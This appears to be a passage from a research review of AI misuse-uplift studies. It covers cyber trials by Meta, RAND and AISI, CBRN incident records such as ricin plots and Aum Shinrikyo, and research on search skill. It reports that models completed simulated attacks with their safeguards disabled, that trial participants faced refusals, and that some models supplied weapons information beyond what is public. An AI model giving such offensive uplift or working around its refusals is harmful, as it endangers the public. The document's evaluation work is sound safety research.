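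Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in one passage and any benefit to novices marginal in another. They also acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects, and that its design doesn't allow sound conclusions about whether the model, chance or bias caused the novices' gain. This more cautious reading is better, since the study gives some evidence that Llama 3 didn't greatly improve novices' performance on easy targets within an hour but can't rule out a moderate benefit.

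### Why the order of the two hours matters

Everyone worked with the web alone first and with the model second. In a study like this, the change from the first hour to the second combines several things:

measured change = effect of the model + effect of going second + difference between the two targets

After an hour on the first target, a participant knows the tools better and may reuse a method on the second. If this practice alone added 0.23 of a phase, it would account for the novices' entire gain. Meta limited what people could carry over by choosing targets that called for different approaches, but general habits would still transfer.

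If everyone had attacked the same computer first, a slightly easier second target could also have made a useless model look helpful. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions only that the two challenges were of similar difficulty, which leaves this possibility open. However, Wan and colleagues explain that Meta randomly assigned half of each group to attack one target first and half to attack the other. Each target therefore appeared about equally often in both hours, so any difference in difficulty should roughly cancel out in the averages. Swapping the targets doesn't remove the effect of practice, because participants always had the model in the second hour.

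Practice would usually bias the results in the model's favor, which makes the lack of a significant gain a little more convincing. But other influences worked against the model. Participants may have felt rushed if a session ran late, and one waited for the model to finish its answers in case the researchers wanted the full text. Nobody can tell whether practice or these other influences had the larger effect.

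Amazon's comparison of first and revised plans has the same weakness. Meta could also have randomised the order of the conditions, but that would have allowed carry-over from model to web-only work, as in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Separate groups avoid both problems but need more participants.

### RAND's randomised trial

RAND used separate groups in a much larger trial for AISI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 and randomly assigned half of its 157 participants to have AI access. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two versions of Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete attack on a practice system.

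Most of the estimated gains in chain completion were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for more technical participants. If half of the participants were novices, each arm had about 40 of them, and the 18-point gain would have a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 20 points. The margin for the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would be wider. Aguirre and colleagues rightly describe the evidence that novices gained more as limited.

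The novices' gains were largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. That would make sense if beginners struggle most when they don't yet know what to look for. Refusals may have reduced the gains. Half of the people with AI access had a request refused, and 40 per cent of that group needed at least three follow-ups.

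RAND's summary describes the control groups as "without AI access" and doesn't specify whether they could search the web. The 18-point figure estimates uplift over search only if they could. Otherwise, it also includes any benefit from search itself, and the gain over search would probably be smaller.

### How common the web baseline is in cyber

Other studies of people using AI for hacking address different questions. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), one inexperienced tester recorded almost a year of learning with an AI hacking framework that the other participants did not have. This record can show where a beginner gets stuck, but with only one person, we can't separate the framework's effect from that of talent, effort or a year of practice. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025), a review of work on analysing programs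 without their source code, lists a study by Basque and colleagues of people working with LLMs. The entry mentions a survey of 153 people and two hacking challenges, but no web-only group.

Competitions offer larger samples. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day Hack The Box contest in which 120 teams used AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions themselves) and 958 teams did not. Experienced teams with AI were considerably more productive, while less skilled teams did worse. In the trials by Meta and RAND, the less skilled participants seemed to gain more, possibly because asking a chatbot for advice takes less skill than running agents. But the teams that used agents may also differ in other ways from those that didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

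An internet-only group is therefore the usual control in biology trials but not in cyber trials. Meta specified that participants had web access in the control condition, but didn't randomise the order of the conditions. RAND did randomise its participants, but specified only that the control groups had no AI. Unpublished trials could change this conclusion. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons, though these three were not necessarily about cyber.

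### What the web offers a hacker

Someone who finds a description of a laboratory method online still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill to use it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, compare this to the gap between owning a good cookbook and being a top chef. They also studied transcripts from the trial by Hong and colleagues and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

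A person who searches the web for help with hacking can find working software that performs a step of the attack, and can use it without understanding every detail of how it works. The web also offers practice ranges, which are computers that people may legally attack to learn. Learners can see at once when an attempt fails and search again, as often as time allows. Many people who solve the exercises on these ranges publish their solutions.

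CoinGeek's *AI tools used for spam, not cybercrime* reports that a study of criminal forums found low-skilled users tend to rely on existing scripts because they work. If attack code for a known weakness is already published, a model may mostly provide what these users could download. It could help more when no such code exists or they can't get it to run.

Meta's results show that the web can be a weak baseline in cyber, even though all this might lead us to expect a stronger one than in biology. The novices had the web and an attack machine with the usual tools already installed, but they completed only about a quarter of the phases in the first hour, perhaps because they couldn't tell which tools to use.

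### Bans on tools and published solutions

Researchers who include an internet-only group in a cyber trial have to decide whether its members may use downloaded tools and published solutions. If they ban tools, "documentation only" would be a more accurate label than "internet-only", because participants can read about an attack but can't use the software that many real attackers would get from the same pages. The trial would also overstate the uplift if people in the model arm could still ask the model to write equivalent code.

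Meta avoided this by installing the tools for everyone. That was fair to both conditions, but it meant participants didn't have to find and set up suitable software themselves. The study therefore doesn't measure how much a model might have helped with that task, or how well good searchers might have managed it on their own.

Published solutions to the exact exercise exist only for practice targets, not for real companies' networks. A participant who finds one has avoided the task, much like the participants who came across answer keys in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. A control group barred from such solutions is still internet-only in a useful sense. Published code that exploits a known weakness in widely used software is different, because a real attacker could use it against any system that hasn't been updated. If researchers ban that too, they are testing whether people can attack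 without published code, and they should describe the result that way.

Any ban on walkthroughs must also cover those in the model's training data. Meta withheld the names of its targets, which made walkthroughs harder to look up. But Llama 3 may have been trained on the same walkthroughs and could have given participants parts of them, help they did not have during the web-only hour. Using new exercises with no published solutions avoids this problem in both arms.

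### Models that act alone

Most cyber evaluations now have no human participants. Of the eight risks that Wan and colleagues assessed in 2024, only one involved people using the model to attack something. In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the evidence of progress is models' scores on hacking challenges, which rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. AISI uses simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out an entire attack on its own.

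This change happened partly because models can now do the work themselves. A chatbot can't handle cells in a lab, but an agent can carry out cyber tasks by typing commands, reading the results and trying again. Testing the agent alone therefore covers a danger that a trial of human users would miss. These tests are also quick and cheap. RAND's human trial took about five months, and by the time its results appeared four months later, newer models had made them out of date.

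AISI's latest test, described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), used a simulated company network, Zero Energy, into which AISI had not deliberately built any route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

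Zero Energy had no human control arm, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The models also ran without internet access, so the test, like a benchmark, can't measure uplift over search. Even if a person could just start the model and match its perfect record, the uplift would depend on how often that person would have succeeded with the web alone. A model's failure doesn't prove that uplift is zero either because, as AISI noted, a person steering the agent might improve its results.

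Some of these tests include human performance, but only as a measure of task difficulty. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that AISI's "time horizon" tests grade tasks by how long a human expert would need. A six-hour expert time, for example, doesn't show how many novices would finish the task with a search engine, or how many more would finish it with a model.

RAND's follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a comparison because it reused the challenges from the human trial. The researchers gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets Claude write and run programs, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with simple prompts and a little human help when a process froze. People in the earlier trial had eight hours and almost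 never solved the harder challenges, even with chatbots.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, and given the earlier failures, a large gain over unaided novices is likely on the harder tasks. But the researchers ran the agent themselves, so they didn't measure how many novices would install it, get past its safeguards and notice when it had stalled. In at least one attempt, a model also used progress that a different model had left on the target, so that attempt did not start from a clean system.

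## What is known about attackers' access to information

The control participants in these trials stand in for attackers who have no AI model. They have a fast internet connection and no reason to fear that their searches will alert the police, but most of them can't ask a friend who has done the task before. How well a measured uplift applies to real attackers depends partly on how much such differences matter. The evidence about attackers comes mostly from court cases, news reports and a few interviews with prisoners, and it contains more about why plots failed than about what the plotters had read.

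### What the comparison takes for granted

Both arms of a trial follow nearly the same rules, so an unrealistic rule distorts the measured uplift only when it affects one arm more than the other. Suppose people with only the web average 30 marks out of 100 and people who also have a model average 50, for an uplift of 20. Outside the trial, both groups could also ask an experienced accomplice. If the accomplice's advice added 15 marks to both averages, the uplift would still be 20. However, an accomplice and a model can answer many of the same questions, so the advice might help the web-only group more, raising the averages to 45 and 55. The uplift would then be 10 instead of 20.

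The table applies this reasoning to eight features of a typical internet-only arm, assuming that a model can partly replace a resource the control group lacks and partly offset a handicap that real attackers have and volunteers don't.

| Feature of the control arm | Attackers who differ | Control group compared with them | Likely error in measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, fast web access | People in war zones or under heavy censorship | Stronger | Too small |
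| Fluent English | People who read little English | Stronger | Too small |
| Usually no paid journals | Students, researchers and others with a library login | Weaker | Too large |
| No posting of questions | Forum members and people with an adviser online | Weaker | Too large |
| No colleagues | Members of groups | Weaker | Too large |
| Fixed hours | People who can spend months or years | Weaker | Too large if the model mainly saves time |
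| No fear of surveillance | People trying to avoid detection | Stronger | Too small if the model is private |
| A paid volunteer's motivation | Committed attackers | Weaker | Probably too large |

Individual trials depart from this list (RAND's participants worked in groups of three, for example), and no trial has varied the conditions one at a time. The table can therefore show only the direction of each condition's effect, not its size.

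Some of the directions could also reverse. Someone whose connection is too poor for web search usually can't load a chatbot either, so the first row applies mainly to people who run a downloaded model on their own computer. Surveillance could also deter people from using either tool, since a company that hosts a chatbot can read what people ask it, and a cautious attacker might avoid both the chatbot and the search engine. RAND limited its teams to English sources, which put the control group at a disadvantage compared with a plotter who reads several languages. A longer trial gives the control group more time to catch up, but also gives people with a model more time to learn to use it well.

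Motivation is the hardest feature of an attacker to imitate. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant in Amazon's trial a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and a motive. A persona may help participants plan from an attacker's point of view, but it can't make them care whether the plan works. But real attackers are not always more persistent than volunteers, since they can drop a difficult weapon for an easier one.

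### What the incident records contain

The main public record of attacks and plots outside state programmes began as the POICN database. Binder and Ackerman (2021) introduced it in *Pick Your POICN*, with 517 events from 1990 to 2017 that involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. It covers ideologically motivated incidents. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, says in *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database* that it includes failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots" as well as attacks. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes an updated version with 593 events up to 2024 and a separate database of 541 individual perpetrators that also includes ordinary criminals.

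Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, only 28 used a biological agent, and none since 2011 has used one other than a toxin. A trial in which people write a protocol for recovering a virus therefore models a kind of attacker with almost no recorded examples. The trial can still be worthwhile because a rare attack could be catastrophic, but researchers have very little history against which to check their assumptions.

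About a third of the perpetrators (184 of 541) acted alone, 47 per cent belonged to formal groups, and 19 per cent belonged to small independent cells. Most trials have participants work alone, so in this respect they represent a minority of known perpetrators. Of the 184 who acted alone, 136 had a criminal motive and only 27 had a known ideological one. The motives in RAND's scenarios and Amazon's personas were closer to those of the ideological perpetrators.

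Perpetrators can be well educated and still lack chemical or biological skills. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, argues in CTC Sentinel (2026) that terrorists are often well educated. In 2006, he and a colleague studied 79 people behind five major jihadist attacks and found that more than half had attended university, and that more than half of those had studied scientific or technical subjects. Binder, however, concludes that perpetrators generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Engineering was the most popular subject in Bergen's sample, and an engineer may never have worked in a biology laboratory. If attackers tend to be educated but lack these skills, the educated beginners whom Hong and colleagues recruited for their laboratory trial are a more reasonable choice than they may seem.

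Binder's figures are too incomplete to settle the question. Of the 148 perpetrators whose education is known, 105 had at least some university education, but the database has no information on the education of the other 393. Newspapers may be more likely to mention a degree than the lack of one, which would inflate the known share. Binder gives no figures for what perpetrators read or whom they asked. The data also cannot show how many could read English. The United States and Britain account for 42 per cent of the perpetrators, but Binder thinks the American share mainly reflects how open the country's courts are.

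Attackers have not needed expertise to kill people. Twelve individuals in the database each killed at least five people, 203 in total, and Binder found evidence of an advanced education for only one of them. But Binder describes sophisticated biological work as extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. The best-known insider is Bruce Ivins, a US government biological weapons researcher who, the FBI concluded, carried out the 2001 anthrax letter attacks alone. A volunteer with a browser cannot match the colleagues, journals and laboratory available to an insider like him.

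### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented biological programme outside a state belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) draws on accounts by key insiders. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises an earlier edition of that study, to which he had contributed, so the two are not independent. The case shows what a group can have besides published information, but it predates widespread use of the web, so it can't show what search would have added.

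Aum was much better equipped than a volunteer who has a browser, a few days and no colleagues. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on its weapons programmes. The head of its biological work had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine, then done doctoral studies in virology. Danzig and colleagues suspect that he got a bacterium the cult needed from a contact at his old university. Another senior member was a physician. Several members travelled to an archive in Serbia to read Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines.

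Volunteers in an uplift trial do, however, have an advantage over real attackers because they don't have to fear the police. Aum's leaders apparently avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections because the police might trace the purchase. In late 1990, after police arrested three of them over a fraudulent land deal, the leaders expected a raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. They did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

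Aum had people and money, but it apparently harmed nobody with its biological weapons. Mouton and colleagues attribute the failure to a poor understanding of the bacterium, and mention a concern that AI could bridge such gaps. Bleek finds many causes, any one of which might have been enough. He thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain, and that its members lacked practical experience with bacteria and bungled much of the work. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the cult's trouble with other weapons to fantastical thinking, ideology and erratic leadership. Better technical information might not have helped a group whose leader kept changing his mind.

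### Ricin plots

Ricin, a plant toxin, appears in many prosecutions, and some of these cases show where the plotters got their information. In Cologne in 2018, police arrested a Tunisian man who, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, was the first jihadist in the West to succeed in making it. Police Chief Magazine's *The Rising Threat of Bioterrorism* reports that his phones held messages from an Islamic State operative abroad who had given him step-by-step instructions. Jamestown Foundation's *Foiled Ricin Plot Raises Specter of ‘More Sophisticated’ IS-inspired Attacks* adds that he had met members of the group through social media. An internet-only arm leaves out this kind of personal instruction, which a chatbot would have had to improve on in this case.

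Looking for help or supplies also exposed plotters to the police. American intelligence had warned Germany about the Cologne plotter's online orders, and a caller to a public hotline had reported him separately. In Paris that same spring, French police intercepted the Telegram messages of a student who had ricin instructions, and arrested him. According to the US Department of Justice, a New York man whose online contact was an undercover agent went to prison for 16 years for trying to acquire the toxin. A real attacker can ask questions that a trial volunteer can't, but the person answering may be an undercover agent.

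People with written instructions for making ricin have had very different results. When British police arrested Kamel Bourgass in 2003, they found instructions and raw material but no ricin, according to the ADL, an American organisation that monitors extremism. The ADL contrasts him with Ian Davison, a white supremacist convicted in 2010, who had a jar of ricin. Having instructions therefore does not distinguish people who succeed from people who fail, although police may have interrupted Bourgass early.

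The attacker who killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in 2024 is the closest match to a control participant. He had twice downloaded an academic article containing the text of an al-Qaeda training manual, according to official inquiry findings quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Southport Inquiry finds fundamental failure by any organisation or multi-agency arrangement*. The Southport Inquiry also describes a "crude preparation" of ricin that he had made from goods he bought. Police found it under his bed only after the attack (Michigan Public, 2026). None of these accounts establishes that he learned to make ricin from the manual, but they show that a teenager could obtain a terrorist manual and make a crude toxin without being stopped.

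He also attacked with a knife, not the poison. Binder counts 32 plots that the perpetrators themselves abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a later plot with conventional weapons. An uplift trial compares biological plans made with and without a model. For some attackers, the realistic alternative to a model-assisted biological plot is a knife, a gun or a truck, and the trial can't measure whether access to a model would lead them to persist with biology.

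Fear of surveillance affected these people unevenly. LBC reports that the Southport attacker deleted his internet history only shortly before he set out, so worry about being watched had evidently not stopped him from searching. Jordan Richardson, who was convicted in Leeds of six terrorism charges, researched how to make explosives, bragged about it, and wrote notes that included instructions for a chemical agent, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. Prosecutors used his research against him, a risk that trial volunteers don't face. The need for secrecy probably hinders careful groups such as Aum more than it hinders impulsive individuals.

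These case files are a skewed sample, because people who order supplies and write to strangers are easier to catch than people who read quietly at home. Plotters may therefore rely on an adviser less often than the records suggest. Detailed research on what plotters read is also scarce. *A critical analysis of the role of the internet* (Holbrook, 2015) bases its account of how people use online material to prepare attacks on a single case.

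### Forums, markets and personal contacts

Evidence on how cybercriminals learn is even thinner. In the study that CoinGeek reported, low-skilled forum users tended to rely on existing scripts. Such a user can ask other members for a working script, complain when it fails and perhaps buy a better one. Wan and colleagues gave Meta's novices one hour alone with a search engine, a much weaker starting point. A trial with that control group would overstate how much a model helps someone already active in such a forum, although it may be a fair comparison for a beginner who hasn't found one.

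Attackers can also buy physical materials instead of learning to make them. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) describes an American who tried to buy several toxins from a seller on an online black market. RAND barred its teams from the dark web, and no research team could let participants buy a poison anyway.

Groups also pass on skills in person, including skill with AI. Bergen cites a July 2026 study in which Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and Islamic State members had come to train them. None of this involved biological weapons, but it suggests that neither arm of an uplift trial, "a person with the web" or "a person with the web and a model", fully describes a militant whose organisation sends teachers.

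### Is information usable because it is online?

The disagreement about internet-only trials is partly about what holds attackers back. Some people believe that dangerous information is already easy to find, so a model can add little. After its own trial, OpenAI described such information as "relatively easy" to find, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*. The Southport case supports this view, since the manual was in an academic article that anyone could download.

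A test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism suggests that AI models can do more than repeat what is on the web. The group asked 27 models questions about weapons of mass destruction, and according to CTC Sentinel, 15 of them supplied information beyond what was publicly available. About a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. But the finding depends on how well the testers knew what was public, and no human participants tried to find the same material by searching.

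Others argue that access to documents is less of an obstacle than finding the right ones, judging them and fitting them together. Gupta and colleagues, for example, warn that a model may help someone turn "dispersed information into a coherent plan of action". The best evidence for this view comes from the trials. On the virology questions set by Zhang and colleagues, novices with the web did far worse than experts with the web, and Anthropic's control participants earned only about a quarter of the marks for their acquisition plans. But some of the experts' lead may have come from what they already knew. Simple weapons may also need little judgement, as the crude ricin in Southport suggests.

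A third view is that hands-on skill matters more than reading of any kind. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* summarises a 2014 book by the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who argues that the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. Danzig made the same point when he presented the Aum study, saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he added that with chemical weapons, by contrast, a trained person can follow a recipe. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials needed for a biological attack. On this view, a trial that scores written plans does not measure the main obstacle.

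Hong and colleagues' trial only partly supports this argument. Few participants in either arm completed the core tasks, which is consistent with it. But more than half of the novices who had only the web learned to grow cells, so practice and online video can supply some of what once required a teacher. Aum's failure is also weaker evidence for the importance of hands-on skill than it first appears, because either bad leadership or a harmless strain alone could have caused it even if the staff had been skilled.

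The evidence suggests that the barriers differ by weapon. A determined person can often find enough information online for a crude toxin or a published software exploit. For a virus, they must make sense of scattered, technical sources and then do the laboratory work, and they may fail at either stage. This doesn't make the web the wrong baseline, because in a trial with ordinary people in the control arm, their scores already reflect any marks lost through poor searching.

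### Which attackers the control arm represents

An internet-only arm reasonably represents a person who acts alone, reads English, has some education but no laboratory training, and knows nobody who could help. The Southport attacker roughly fits that description, and so may other lone plotters who were never noticed. Even for them, the fixed hours of a trial probably make the control group less capable than a real attacker. Participants also have an advantage because they don't need to work in secret, and nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out.

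The internet-only arm poorly represents people with a teacher, such as the Cologne plotter. A model would probably have helped him less than a trial suggests, since someone was already answering his questions. The same applies to insiders, groups with their own scientists and criminals who can buy working tools. A trial can also understate how much a model helps someone who reads little English or has a poor connection but can run a model privately. This could describe some insurgents. At least 43 per cent of the attacks in Binder's database took place amid an active insurgency, although he found very little sign that insurgents had pursued biological weapons.

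## Evidence that people differ in how well they search

A participant in an internet-only arm depends on search skill, like a lone attacker without an AI model. If people differ widely in this skill, the control group's score depends partly on whom the researchers recruited, and a model might help poor searchers much more than good ones. Sociologists and information scientists have studied these differences for years, mostly with quick everyday tasks. More recently, several teams have randomly assigned people to a search engine or a chatbot. People clearly differ in search skill, but the evidence on whether a model narrows the gap is weak and conflicting.

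### The parts of search skill

Searching well takes at least four abilities. A person has to choose search terms by guessing which words a useful page would contain, judge whether a source is reliable and answers the question, combine facts from several pages, and know when to stop.

Someone can be good at one part of searching and poor at another. Xu, Feng and Chen (2023), in *ChatGPT vs. Google*, asked people to find the name of the first woman in space and her age when she flew. Google's first result contained the answer, so choosing search terms was easy, but the page mentioned several people and participants often copied the wrong name. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, set a task that relied more on combining facts. Participants had to pick the car with the higher ratio of cargo space to length, which takes four measurements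 and some arithmetic. Many people with a search engine saved effort by finding a page that listed several of the measurements together.

Subject knowledge is separate from these abilities but helps with all of them. A librarian may search skilfully for papers on viruses without knowing any virology. A virologist who knows few search-engine tricks can still use the field's vocabulary, recognise a doubtful method and tell when an answer is complete.

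White, Dumais and Teevan (2009), in *Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior*, used logs of real searches on medicine, finance, law and computer science to compare the words experts and non-experts typed, the sites they visited and how often their searches succeeded. They then built a model that predicts from people's searches whether they are experts. Earlier research had suggested that experts use different strategies and find what they want more often. The logs show normal behaviour on a large scale, but White and colleagues counted people as experts if they had visited one of a few specialist websites, so part of the difference in sites comes from the definition. Experts may also search for different things, which makes their success hard to compare with that of non-experts.

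*How Medical Expertise Influences Web Search Interaction* (2008) reports that medical experts and non-experts differed in their vocabulary, the sites they visited and how they searched. *An analysis of querying behaviors between domain knowledgeable users and novice users* (Zhang, 2015) found that people who knew more about a subject used more terms per query.

A general test of search skill would miss this kind of advantage, so it couldn't fully explain why experts did so much better than novices in the answer-key trial when both had the web. It would be more useful for comparing novices with each other, since none of them has the vocabulary.

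### How much ordinary users differ

The clearest measurements come from *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), in which the sociologist Eszter Hargittai observed 54 internet users from a New Jersey county in 2001. She chose them at random from people who went online at least once a month for more than email, and 64 per cent of those she invited took part. She asked each person to find five things online and recorded their screens. She gave no hints, set no time limit and encouraged people to keep trying.

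| What people had to find | Succeeded | Average time when successful | Slowest success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music to listen to | 94% | 1.6 min | 7.8 min |
| Tax forms | 94% | 2.5 min | 8.8 min |
| Local cultural events | 87% | 2.2 min | 9.8 min |
| Art by children | 85% | 2.1 min | 8.1 min |
| A comparison of presidential candidates' views on abortion | 61% | 3.8 min | 13.5 min |

Half of the participants found all five, but ten found three or fewer. Speed varied more. Among the 27 people who found all five, the fastest took 2.5 minutes in total and the slowest just over 30. A study that recorded only success would have given these two people the same score.

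The time limit in a misuse trial affects how much search speed matters. Half of Hargittai's participants were still searching after 12 minutes, so with a 12-minute limit, many who were only slower would have failed. Meta's cyber study allowed an hour per target, while RAND gave each planner up to 80 hours, which gives slow searchers a much better chance of catching up.

Performance varied with age and experience, but not significantly with gender. People in their twenties spent about 8 minutes on the five tasks, while people in their fifties spent 19. Those who had been online for two years or less completed 3.2 tasks on average, compared with about 4.5 for those with more experience. The newcomers were also about a decade older, so the effects of age and experience are hard to separate.

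Performance varied less regularly with education. Excluding current students, people with a graduate degree completed 4.4 tasks, those with only a college degree 3.8, and those without a degree 4.1. The group without a degree had only eight members and was younger on average, which may explain why it did better than the college graduates. Still, these figures suggest that education may not be a reliable substitute for a measure of search skill.

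Search engines have improved greatly since 2001, and almost everyone who joins a trial now has years of practice, so the size of the gaps Hargittai observed can't be applied to people today. However, growing up with the internet doesn't seem to remove the differences. Hargittai (2010), in *Digital Na(t)ives?*, found that young adults differed in their online abilities even after she accounted for their internet access and experience. The undergraduates who made up much of the eight-week laboratory trial may therefore have differed too, although probably less than a random sample of adults would.

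### Training and self-assessment

Hargittai argued that governments should pay for training and support as well as internet connections. She didn't train anyone, so we can't tell from her study whether a short lesson works. Her figures on experience do suggest who might benefit from one. People who had been online for three to six years completed almost as many tasks as people with seven or more years (4.47 against 4.50), but took 14.3 minutes instead of 10.6. Practice may help newcomers succeed at first and later mainly make them faster. But there were only five tasks, so the most experienced people had little room to do better.

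Most participants in misuse trials have years of experience browsing the web, so a short lesson would have to teach them something they hadn't picked up that way, such as how to search a database of scientific papers. Such a lesson could still be valuable, but neither Hargittai's results nor the misuse trials show how much it would help.

Researchers could also ask people how well they search, which takes less work than watching them. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) describes an experiment in which 123 information systems students rated their confidence in their own searching before working with Google, ChatGPT, an electronic textbook or none of these. They averaged 49.5 out of 70, with a standard deviation of 9.2, so their confidence varied considerably, but this doesn't show that the more confident students searched better.

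People may misjudge their own results. In the answer-key trial, novices with only the web were often sure of wrong answers. Spatharioti and colleagues found that people using a language model and people using a search engine rated their information equally reliable, even though about half of the language model users had just chosen wrongly on the final task. These ratings concern particular answers and tools, and a person might misjudge one answer but still know roughly how well they search. Researchers therefore need to check self-ratings of search skill against observed tasks, like the ones Hargittai used, before relying on them in a trial.

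### Whether a chatbot narrows the gap

Xu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, though they compared people by education rather than search skill. They recruited 112 Americans and, after excluding those who failed attention checks or gave otherwise invalid responses, analysed 48 who could use only a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and 47 who could use only a Google search tool. Participants had to answer the question about the first woman in space, list five websites for booking a flight between two cities, and check three statements from a news article. Each task was worth 10 points.

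| Task | Google | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First woman in space | 8.19 | 10.00 |
| Flight websites | 9.74 | 9.81 |
| Flight websites, counting only links to the right route | 8.88 | 5.00 |
| Fact-checking | 8.37 | 5.83 |

The average score across the three tasks was 8.77 with Google and 8.55 with the chatbot, which was not a significant difference. People with the chatbot reported finishing in about 11 minutes, compared with 19 for those with Google. The scores depend on how the flight websites are counted, and under the stricter count the averages are about 8.5 with Google and 6.9 with the chatbot.

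On the space question and the fact-checking task, people with more education did better with Google, but education made no difference with the chatbot. Xu and colleagues describe this as a levelling effect, but a smaller gap does not always mean that weaker participants did better. On the space question, the less educated caught up because everyone with the chatbot got full marks. On the fact-checking task, chatbot users did worse than Google users at every level of education, with the largest drop among the most educated. About 70 per cent of chatbot users accepted a false date in the first statement.

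The comparison is also less certain than the word "levelling" suggests. The 47 Google users were spread over several levels of education, so some levels had few people, and Hargittai's results show that education can be a poor guide to how well people search. Xu and colleagues asked about experience with search engines only after the tasks, when a frustrating or easy session could have affected the answers.

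Spatharioti and colleagues recorded how participants used a language model or a search engine, but collected no information on their backgrounds, so they couldn't compare strong and weak searchers. Their first experiment, in 2023, randomly assigned 90 people to use GPT-3.5 or a search engine for five choices between cars. On the first four, about 95 per cent of choices were right with the model and 92 per cent with the search engine, and people took an average of 1.6 minutes with the model and 3.4 with the search engine. The times also varied less with the model, but that would happen even if everyone took half as long.

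For the last choice, Spatharioti and colleagues picked a car whose cargo space the model tended to get wrong. Accuracy stayed at 93 per cent with the search engine and fell to 47 per cent with the model. Of the 51 people using the model, 30 asked a single question, and 23 of those chose wrongly. Most of the 23 had pasted in the question from their instructions. The 11 people who asked four or more questions all chose correctly. They had broken the problem into simpler questions, which the model answered correctly. Nobody in the group spotted a mistake and went back to check it.

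Breaking a problem into parts also helps with a search engine, so some of what makes a good searcher probably helps with a chatbot too. If so, search skill overlaps with AI literacy, the ability to get useful work out of an AI model, and poor searchers might gain less from a model than we would expect from their web-only scores. The numbers are small, though, and Spatharioti and colleagues did not test the same people with both tools.

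Their second experiment suggests that stopping too early is not a fixed trait. All 120 participants used a language model, but some saw red highlighting on figures the model had assigned a low probability. On the difficult choice, 26 per cent of people without highlighting were right, compared with 53 and 58 per cent in two groups that had it. Most people who saw the red highlighting asked at least one more question.

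Larger trials on politics found that people learned about as much, on average, with a chatbot as with a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran trials in Britain with 2,858 participants. People researched political topics with one of the two tools, and AISI, where most of the team worked, reports that knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount with either. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, included a group with no outside help in two American survey experiments. People with ChatGPT learned more than that group, but not substantively more than people with Google.

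Two tools can produce the same average score even if one narrows the gap between good and poor searchers. If a chatbot raised poor searchers' scores by 10 points and lowered good searchers' scores by 10, the gap would shrink by 20 points, but in a group with equal numbers of each, the average score would be the same with either tool. When the size of an effect differs between kinds of people, researchers call it effect modification.

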